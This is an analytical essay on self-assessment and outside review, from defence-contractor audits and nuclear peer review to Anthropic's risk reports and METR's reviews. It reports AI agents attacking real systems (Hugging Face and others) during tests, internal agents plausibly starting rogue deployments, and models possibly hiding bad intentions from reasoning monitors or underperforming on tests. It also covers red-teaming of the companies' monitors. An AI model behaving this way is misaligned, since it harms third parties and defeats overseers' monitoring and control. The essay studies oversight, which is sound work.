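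As a remedy, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and simplified it in 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes its three levels. Contractors with the least sensitive information would keep assessing themselves. Those with sensitive defence information would need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years, and government assessors would examine those with the most critical information. The programme began with self-assessments in November 2025, and the requirement for private assessors was due a year later.

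CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reported that the department suspended that requirement in July 2026, after small suppliers complained about costs and long waits. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that the Small Business Administration estimated a small firm's compliance cost at about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessor and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two groups of firms are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor.

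The shortage of assessors was at least as serious. There were about 100 assessors for more than 120,000 small firms, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026). If all those firms needed a certificate every three years, each assessor would have to complete about 400 assessments a year. GAO had warned in March that the department had not documented how it would cope with too few assessors.

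The prospect of outside audits may have made defense contractors more realistic about their readiness. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that in a survey for a vendor, 65% had high confidence in their self-assessed readiness in 2026, down from 94% two years earlier. Only 1% said they were fully ready. Yet their self-assigned scores had reached a record high, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. MeriTalk reported that in another survey, only 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed the first time, although nearly all had paid for help to prepare. These are contractors' own accounts, but they suggest that outside assessors find problems that well-prepared companies miss.

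Contractors still faced some pressure to comply after the suspension. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% of contractors in a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out these assessments, were already certified or still working towards certification. Few subcontractors said that the larger companies they supply had dropped the requirement. False claims also remain risky. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that two related contractors agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate self-assessments, although the government did not allege a data breach.

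The outside audits were still on hold later that month, when small contractors testified to Congress. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one witness, who runs a five-person company, said he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs. He wanted the department to keep the standard but apply it to less information. Because the department paused outside audits before they became widespread, we can't yet tell from the programme whether certification reduces data theft.

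### What the nuclear industry had that the others lacked

The utilities that INPO reviewed also ran it, which was an obvious conflict of interest. But no single plant could switch to a more lenient reviewer, as a food supplier could switch auditors, and INPO's income didn't depend on pleasing any one client. The utilities also had a strong reason to want accurate reviews of one another, because an accident at the worst plant would threaten them all. When PwC assessed Facebook, no comparable group of peer companies was waiting for the results.

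Nuclear reviewers also worked alongside a regulator, the NRC, which could close a plant and had its own inspectors on site. These inspectors could compare INPO's reports with what they had seen themselves. At Peach Bottom, where INPO's private criticism had failed, the NRC acted on information it had confirmed itself. The FTC could punish Facebook but relied heavily on the assessors to know when to do so. The Department of Defense could refuse a contract but had too few people to check most contractors.

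Like the utilities, AI developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict laws on the rest. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could describe their mistakes to one another without helping a rival win customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, which makes it harder for them to share findings as INPO's members did.

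## What self-assessment has shown and changed at AI developers

Like defence contractors, AI developers assess themselves, using anything from a short web questionnaire to a report of almost 200 pages. These methods differ mainly in whether the answers stay inside the company, as with a private questionnaire, or are published in a self-report or risk report that gives outsiders something to check.

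### Private questionnaires

Several governments and companies offer free, voluntary questionnaires to organisations that build or use AI. An expert group wrote the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI for the European Commission. The British government designed AI Management Essentials mainly for smaller companies, and Singapore's AI Verify combines questions about a company's procedures with technical tests of its model.

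Google's SAIF Risk Assessment is a typical self-assessment (SAIF is the Secure AI Framework, Google's set of recommended security practices). In *SAIF Risk Assessment*, Adkins and Venables (2024) describe a questionnaire that asks a developer how it trains and tests its models, who has access to the models and data, and how it prevents attacks. The tool immediately generates a report that lists specific risks, explains why it assigned each one, and recommends controls to reduce them.

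The questions cover access to data, among other topics. Suppose one question, invented here as an example, asks who can change the training data, and an employee answers that any engineer can do so without a colleague's approval. The tool might then list the risk of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data to make the model misbehave, and suggest tighter access controls. Adkins and Venables describe no step in which anyone verifies the answers or checks months later whether the developer has restricted access. If the employee has no authority over the data, the manager who does may never see the report.

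In the trials with doctors, feedback helped more when it included specific suggestions, which the SAIF tool provides. But those doctors learned something from the feedback because someone had measured their work. The SAIF tool relies only on the developer's own answers, so a developer that wrongly believes only ten people can change its training data will get a reassuring report. The tool is therefore probably more useful to a small company that has never heard of data poisoning than to a leading developer with its own security researchers.

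Adkins and Venables were announcing a new tool, so they could not yet compare developers' security before and after using it. Counting completed questionnaires or asking users if they liked the advice would not show whether the tool changes practice.

### Self-reports that anyone can read

In 2023 the G7 group of large economies began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, then designed a form for companies to report how they follow the code. The pilot version, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), mixes yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions. For example, companies tick the kinds of testing they use and describe the limitations of their quantitative evaluations.

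One yes-or-no question is whether a company uses its testing to decide what to do about the risks it identifies. A company that answers yes must also describe its actions. The imaginary developer with the untested biology filter could truthfully answer yes because it acts on many other findings. It could then describe its release procedure in detail without mentioning the exception that the vice-president signed.

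The OECD also told companies to leave out confidential or proprietary information, since details of how they develop models can be sensitive. This instruction is reasonable for a voluntary form, but it excludes much of what an auditor would ask for first, such as failed tests and records of release decisions.

In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed the first reports, from organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fujitsu. It found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how a model behaves. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Apart from some large companies, few organisations made much use of watermarks or other technical means of showing where content came from.

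The OECD concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure. It relied on the companies' own reports and had no earlier round to compare them with. The reports describe the kinds of tests each company claims to run, but don't show whether the tests are any good or what happened when a model failed one. The finding about watermarks is easier to believe, because companies gain little by admitting that they don't use a recommended tool.

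Publication could still improve practice. A company that publicly claims to test every model before release will be embarrassed if a leak shows otherwise. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science and technology, argued that voluntary reporting can also spread good practice to smaller firms. This is plausible, but Responsible Care's members also reported their progress and improved no faster than other chemical companies. However, they reported to a trade association, so they didn't face the same risk of public embarrassment.

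### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

A risk report contains much more evidence than an OECD form, because a developer uses it to argue that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months.

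One of the four risks it assessed was that AI models might automate research and development. If models did most of researchers' work, technology could advance so quickly that one country or company gained enormous power, or that people lost control of the models. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company and so was far from automating all of the company's research.

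Anthropic's tests no longer helped much in showing that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model had reached or nearly reached the highest score the test could measure. On another, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability, but the model scored 0.613. It solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems on a public benchmark, but the company's conclusion now depended mainly on its employees' opinions.

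Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. It reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff explained that the model couldn't manage an ambiguous task lasting a week and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

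### How the survey's design affected its result

METR obtained the survey's questions from Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey.

The most obvious problem is the answer scale. On the crucial question, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic was trying to show that the risk was very low, but it would have got the same result if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%. METR considered this a significant issue and recommended adding an answer such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

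Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Both explanations may be true, since the question was complicated. But Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct misreadings that made the model look too capable but would have missed any that made it look too weak.

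METR called the follow-up a minor issue. It said that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up arguably matters more than METR suggested, because nearly a third of the respondents had not chosen the lowest answer before it. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, the document it published about the model's tests, but its summary of the survey in the risk report mentioned only the final result.

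Even the final result was inaccurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question during the follow-up and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. In the summary of its original review, METR classed the miscount as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, but it dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

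The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the next level of precautions in Anthropic's policy, and employees read in the first line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could easily tell which answer the company expected. They may also have known that a different answer could mean more work or a delay. METR considered the wording a minor issue and recommended making it neutral.

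METR likewise treated the small sample as a minor problem. If 10% of Anthropic's technical staff had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 18% of the time. The actual sample wasn't random, because Anthropic chose people from different kinds of jobs. That was a sensible way to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, but a larger survey could have done the same with less risk of missing a minority view.

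A larger survey would not help if employees are bad at judging what AI can do. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical when respondents who hadn't used a model much estimated what it could do with better tools. Some of the employees' experience was also with earlier versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

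METR's broadest objection was to asking employees whether the model could replace a researcher. AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing anyone. For example, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the research topics. Every employee could then correctly answer no, and the danger Anthropic was trying to rule out could still be present.

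METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's self-assessment that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The survey did little to support the rating.

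### New measures in August and September

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, assessed more capable models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a test of how far models could substitute for the company's researchers. A released model, Mythos 5, scored 50.3%, and an unreleased one, Model 2, scored 62.8%. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic found its models were improving at an increasing rate, but had not reached its policy's threshold of twice the rate before AI assistance.

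These measures address two weaknesses of the February survey. A percentage score can show changes that a box marked "under 50%" doesn't show, and the pace of progress can reveal acceleration even when models don't fully replace anyone. METR had recommended looking for earlier signs of acceleration. But Anthropic had already said in February that it hoped to develop new methods as its old tests became less useful, so the criticism may not have caused the change.

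Better measures did not settle whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had also reworded some of its thresholds. Mowshowitz thought the new wording on automated research was harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the threshold for new biological weapons, which now covered only whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a leading developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. If he is right about both, a developer's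 thresholds predict its decisions less well than they seem to.

In September, Anthropic introduced a measure based on work records instead of employees' opinions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the company examined Slack messages and other internal documents to estimate how much of its AI research Claude led, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Work records cover many more tasks than 16 people can remember, and using them doesn't require anyone to guess what a model might do in three months. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

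Estimates of AI's effect on research still depend heavily on what is measured. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR collected employees' views through informal Slack polls and interviews for a study it published in November. Those using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet METR estimated from test scores that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both figures can be right, because improving models takes computing power and successful ideas as well as quick work. A developer that reported only one figure could give a very different impression of the danger depending on which it chose.

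Mint also reports that during one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. This figure reflects safety practice more directly, though imperfectly, since some safety research depends more on people than on computers. But if Anthropic publishes it regularly, as it plans to do with its new set of measures, outsiders will be able to see whether the share falls when competition gets tougher.

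### What insiders can find

The staff survey had faults, but it took little time and drew on people who had worked with the model, while METR's November study took 11 weeks. A developer that releases models every few months can't wait that long to learn about every weakness, but it can ask its employees before each release. The surveyed employees also noticed problems that Anthropic's tests had missed. For example, a model that had almost reached the top score on a set of research tasks still struggled to change its plans when it learned something new.

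A written self-assessment also gives outsiders much more to examine than a discussion in which managers agree that a model is safe. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) let an internal stress-testing team and METR read the passages it had removed from the public version, and it edited the report partly in response to their reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later examined the August report's argument about misaligned models using only Anthropic's internal version. METR found the missing answer in the February survey because Anthropic had written down its method and shared the details.

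Risk reports can also reveal serious mistakes. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for some contractors for 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting intended only for internal use had disabled the filters and the logs that would have shown the problem. Anthropic then used a Claude model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

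The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of this gap. In February, it had rated that risk as "very low but not negligible" and listed the filters among its protections, along with manual vetting of users exempt from them. Its staff had described the protections as they were meant to work, so the rating relied on a safeguard that Anthropic did not know was not working for everyone.

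Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a good deal of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A company that wanted only to look responsible would probably have left that information out. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of it, and readers of a self-assessment can't check that.

It is harder to find a decision that Anthropic made because of a risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be holding the model back because it is too dangerous, because it could help competitors move faster, or because it is too specialised for customers. Only the first reason would clearly put safety before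 sales.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The evidence was in Anthropic's own test transcripts, but the company did not begin reviewing them until 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

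## What confidential outside reviews have changed at AI developers

About nine months before Anthropic began reading those transcripts, the outside reviewer METR advised it to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports, studied four developers at once, and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It usually publishes the terms of a review along with its findings, so its reviews are probably the best place to look for changes that confidential scrutiny has caused.

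### The pilot review of 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. On 20 August 2025, it gave a small METR team the full draft, marked with the passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and permission to ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, what Apollo had seen while testing an early version of Opus 4.

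Besides commenting on the draft, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked it to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to quietly underperform at the abilities the safety tests were meant to detect. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

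The checklist led to the best-documented change in any of these reviews. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A model that is punished in training for writing down such intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in three models.

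An outsider's question led Anthropic to discover that it was wrong about its own training, and the immediate result was a more accurate document. METR also proposed that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on models' reasoning. Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models, which METR found promising. Those steps would change a procedure if Anthropic took them.

METR also shortened its list of objections, from 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review to 9 minor and 3 significant ones in the published version. Some of the published issues were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original 23. According to METR, Anthropic's final report addressed many of the dropped issues.

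These numbers describe issues with Anthropic's claims, not repairs to a model. METR called an issue significant if it cast meaningful doubt on one of those claims without affecting the main conclusion. For example, METR objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of poisoning a future model's training data. Anthropic could have settled that objection with a clear explanation, without making the data any harder to poison.

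METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic had already released both models, so the review had no release to delay.

The review also relied heavily on Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers and let METR contact employees privately, but METR managed to interview only one before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models.

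Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because of a nondisclosure agreement. It made no changes and agreed to link to METR's review. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check the text for leaked secrets but would not approve the conclusions. Because METR's main conclusion was favourable, this case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept to that understanding if the conclusion had been damning.

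METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions and found them small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they can learn from METR whether it matters. At METR's suggestion, the final risk report included more information about the evidence behind one of the redacted comparisons between models.

In the same month, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up, as it records in *Updates*. Anyone can download gpt-oss and run it on their own computers, so OpenAI can't withdraw it if someone later discovers a danger. Advice on how to test a model, like METR's, can change what a developer measures, whereas comments on a finished risk report mostly change how the developer describes the results.

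### Reviews in two versions

In October 2025, readers learned about METR's earlier objections mainly from a footnote counting them. METR was more open in 2026, when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. Both reviews have an appendix on the differences between them (METR, 2026), so readers can see which objections METR dropped after Anthropic revised its text. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in some places.

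METR did the same in May with the section of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on a survey of 16 employees. The two sides exchanged drafts and comments over about eight weeks. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. The effect was small. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* removed one significant issue that was in the original review, the miscounted survey answer, and one minor issue. METR recommended reading the original review because that version assessed the risk report as Anthropic had first written it.

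That advice protects readers from being misled when a review leads to revisions. Suppose a reviewer finds ten errors, the company corrects them all, and the reviewer then publishes a favourable report on the corrected text. Readers would conclude that the company assesses itself well, although it had needed an outsider to find the errors. Publishing both versions gives the company credit for the corrections without hiding the mistakes.

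The larger criticism, that the evidence did not support the rating, still stood. If Anthropic had been waiting for METR's approval to release the model, that criticism would have been a reason to gather better evidence first. But customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for about three months, so the review came too late to affect the release decision that the assessment was supposed to support. A review this late can still improve the next assessment.

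A developer can also keep evidence from the public without redacting anything. Anthropic asked for no comments on specific redactions in this section, but the section relied substantially on evidence only the company held, including internal tests and the survey. METR saw some of this evidence and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a company has withheld.

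### One public report on four companies

METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it wanted to assess whole companies instead of single models, and to combine the results into an assessment of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot from February 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI, according to *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each participant, and then a public report on all four after the participants decided which non-public facts it could disclose.

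METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to stop, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

No participant had the right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. Companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

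Each company could leave the pilot without a public announcement until it had approved any of its non-public information for publication. If a fifth company had joined and then left because METR's findings were embarrassing, readers would have seen the same list of four names. There is no sign that this happened, but under those terms an outsider could not rule it out.

The option to leave can affect a report even when no company uses it, because it gives the evaluator a reason to keep the companies content. METR said that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the pilot's design, and that it had objected only to redactions that seemed important. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the public report doesn't mark each place where a detail is missing.

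METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. This standard is reasonable if METR also applied it to flattering claims, but applying it only to criticism would make the companies look somewhat better than the evidence warrants, even if every published sentence is true. One reader commented beneath the report that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, as it explains in *Featured Research*, but it does accept free access to companies' models.

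The format removed much of the peer pressure that INPO had relied on at nuclear plants. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, so a participant had little reason to fear looking worse than a competitor. The detailed findings are in the private reports, so outsiders cannot tell which of the weaknesses METR described, if any, the companies later fixed.

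### Three sets of terms at one company

By the autumn of 2026, METR was working at Anthropic under several agreements. In METR's October review of the risk report's argument about misaligned models, Jurkovic and colleagues explain that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes to the wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed none of their conclusions.

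Anthropic had just announced different terms for METR's new embedded evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, and the final terms gave it no veto over METR's findings. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models would remain off limits.

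METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up began earlier and had its own terms. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended much on the redacted information. Under these terms, the study produced the most important finding in the series, though its evidence was also the most heavily redacted.

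### What METR found about acceleration

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of its rate of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it reached that threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Crossing the threshold should therefore change what the company does.

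METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed staff. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

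METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the version written for internal readers. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

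METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two," which could describe 1.1 as well as 1.97. KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR found the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Only someone who had read both versions could have discovered this. That is a good argument for letting outsiders see confidential documents, but the public benefited only because METR was also free to publish its conclusion.

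METR thought it only plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the acceleration threshold by 15 July. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, wrote that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed it, as Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor can clearly confirm or refute. The acceleration threshold, unusually, is numerical, yet well-informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it.

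### The redacted evidence

METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

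The published test scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord disputes what this shows about Anthropic's progress, because one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run. Larger runs tend to give a one-off jump in ability. If that explains part of the rise, Anthropic's progress may have become only about 1.4 times as fast.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's conclusion didn't rest mainly on the test scores, which were the only part of its analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may well be right, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. But Ord can't check that evidence for mistakes. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked part of METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. His check supports METR's reading of the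 scores but doesn't test the redacted reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information. He said it could also give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He added that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently, and that many of them matched his own.

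The roadmap argument for redaction is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a method for speeding it up is harmful. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the same redactions, so readers can't tell which passages it removed to protect the public and which to protect its lead. A regulator, or another reader with no stake in the company's sales, could judge the reasons for the redactions without publishing the method.

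Anthropic had made only small redactions to its pilot report a year earlier and none to the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It had more to remove from the November study because METR saw far more sensitive material there than in the other two. The candour view predicts this pattern, since a company that can redact a report has less reason to keep its secrets from the reviewer. But the redactions also take away outsiders' ability to check the reviewer.

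### Anthropic's later admission

Soon after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company based this on its current pace and on what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do as a result.

METR said in public that the threshold had plausibly been reached, and Anthropic then agreed, but Anthropic had other reasons to change its position. Its August report covered the period up to 15 July, and The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training one stronger model in August and September and another in September and October. The company might have reached the same conclusion from these models without METR. On the day METR published, McCandlish had also promised that Anthropic would soon release its own analysis, including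 where it stood against its policy.

The listing may also have mattered, because companies that mislead investors risk lawsuits and penalties, which are stronger incentives than an evaluator's criticism. If that is why Anthropic spoke plainly in the filing, the episode supports the leverage view. METR's finding could still have contributed, because Anthropic would have found it awkward to tell investors that the threshold was some way off when an independent reviewer had just published the opposite.

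However, investors might not punish the company for this finding. Faster research may mean better products and higher revenue, so news that worries safety researchers could please shareholders. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, expresses hope that investors will press for better safety controls and suggests rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That law requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and, at many public companies, requires an independent auditor to verify the assessment. Such rules would help most with failures that cost shareholders money.

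So far, the admission is only a change in a document. It would lead to a change in procedures if Anthropic strengthened its security and monitoring, as it should under its policy, and to a change in decisions if Anthropic held back a model until it had done so.

### Attacking the safeguards

Most of METR's reviews examined a company's argument that its models were safe, but twice in 2026 METR tried to break a company's safeguards. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had started the exercise. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities.

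A developer can act on a vulnerability more easily than on a criticism of an argument, because an engineer can fix the vulnerability and the person who found it can try the attack again. If the attack then fails, the company is harder to attack in at least one way. A working attack is also the kind of specific feedback that helped doctors most.

Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work before some models are released. The repairs that Brundage and colleagues cite are among the best examples of confidential scrutiny leading to practical change, because the problems were found while the developer could still fix the product.

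The published examples are skewed towards favourable cases, and most of these repairs probably cost little compared with delaying a model. They show that developers fix some of what outsiders find, particularly when an engineer can do it before the planned release, but they can't show what proportion of serious findings led to a repair.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

Developers made their most expensive decisions after accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Korea Times reports four break-ins by Anthropic's models, all during cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner ran.

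Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved staff to security work.

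These decisions slowed the companies down in a fierce competition. Nothing comparable followed any of METR's published reviews. The difference is less surprising given that METR mostly told managers in its reviews that an argument was weak or a risk was plausible, while the incidents had victims and drew press coverage and questions from legislators. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack on 30 September.

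Some of the responses also had drawbacks for safety. Pausing external cybersecurity evaluations prevents another accident of the same kind, but it also means the company learns less about what its models can do. Whether the pause was an improvement depends on what Anthropic changed before resuming the evaluations.

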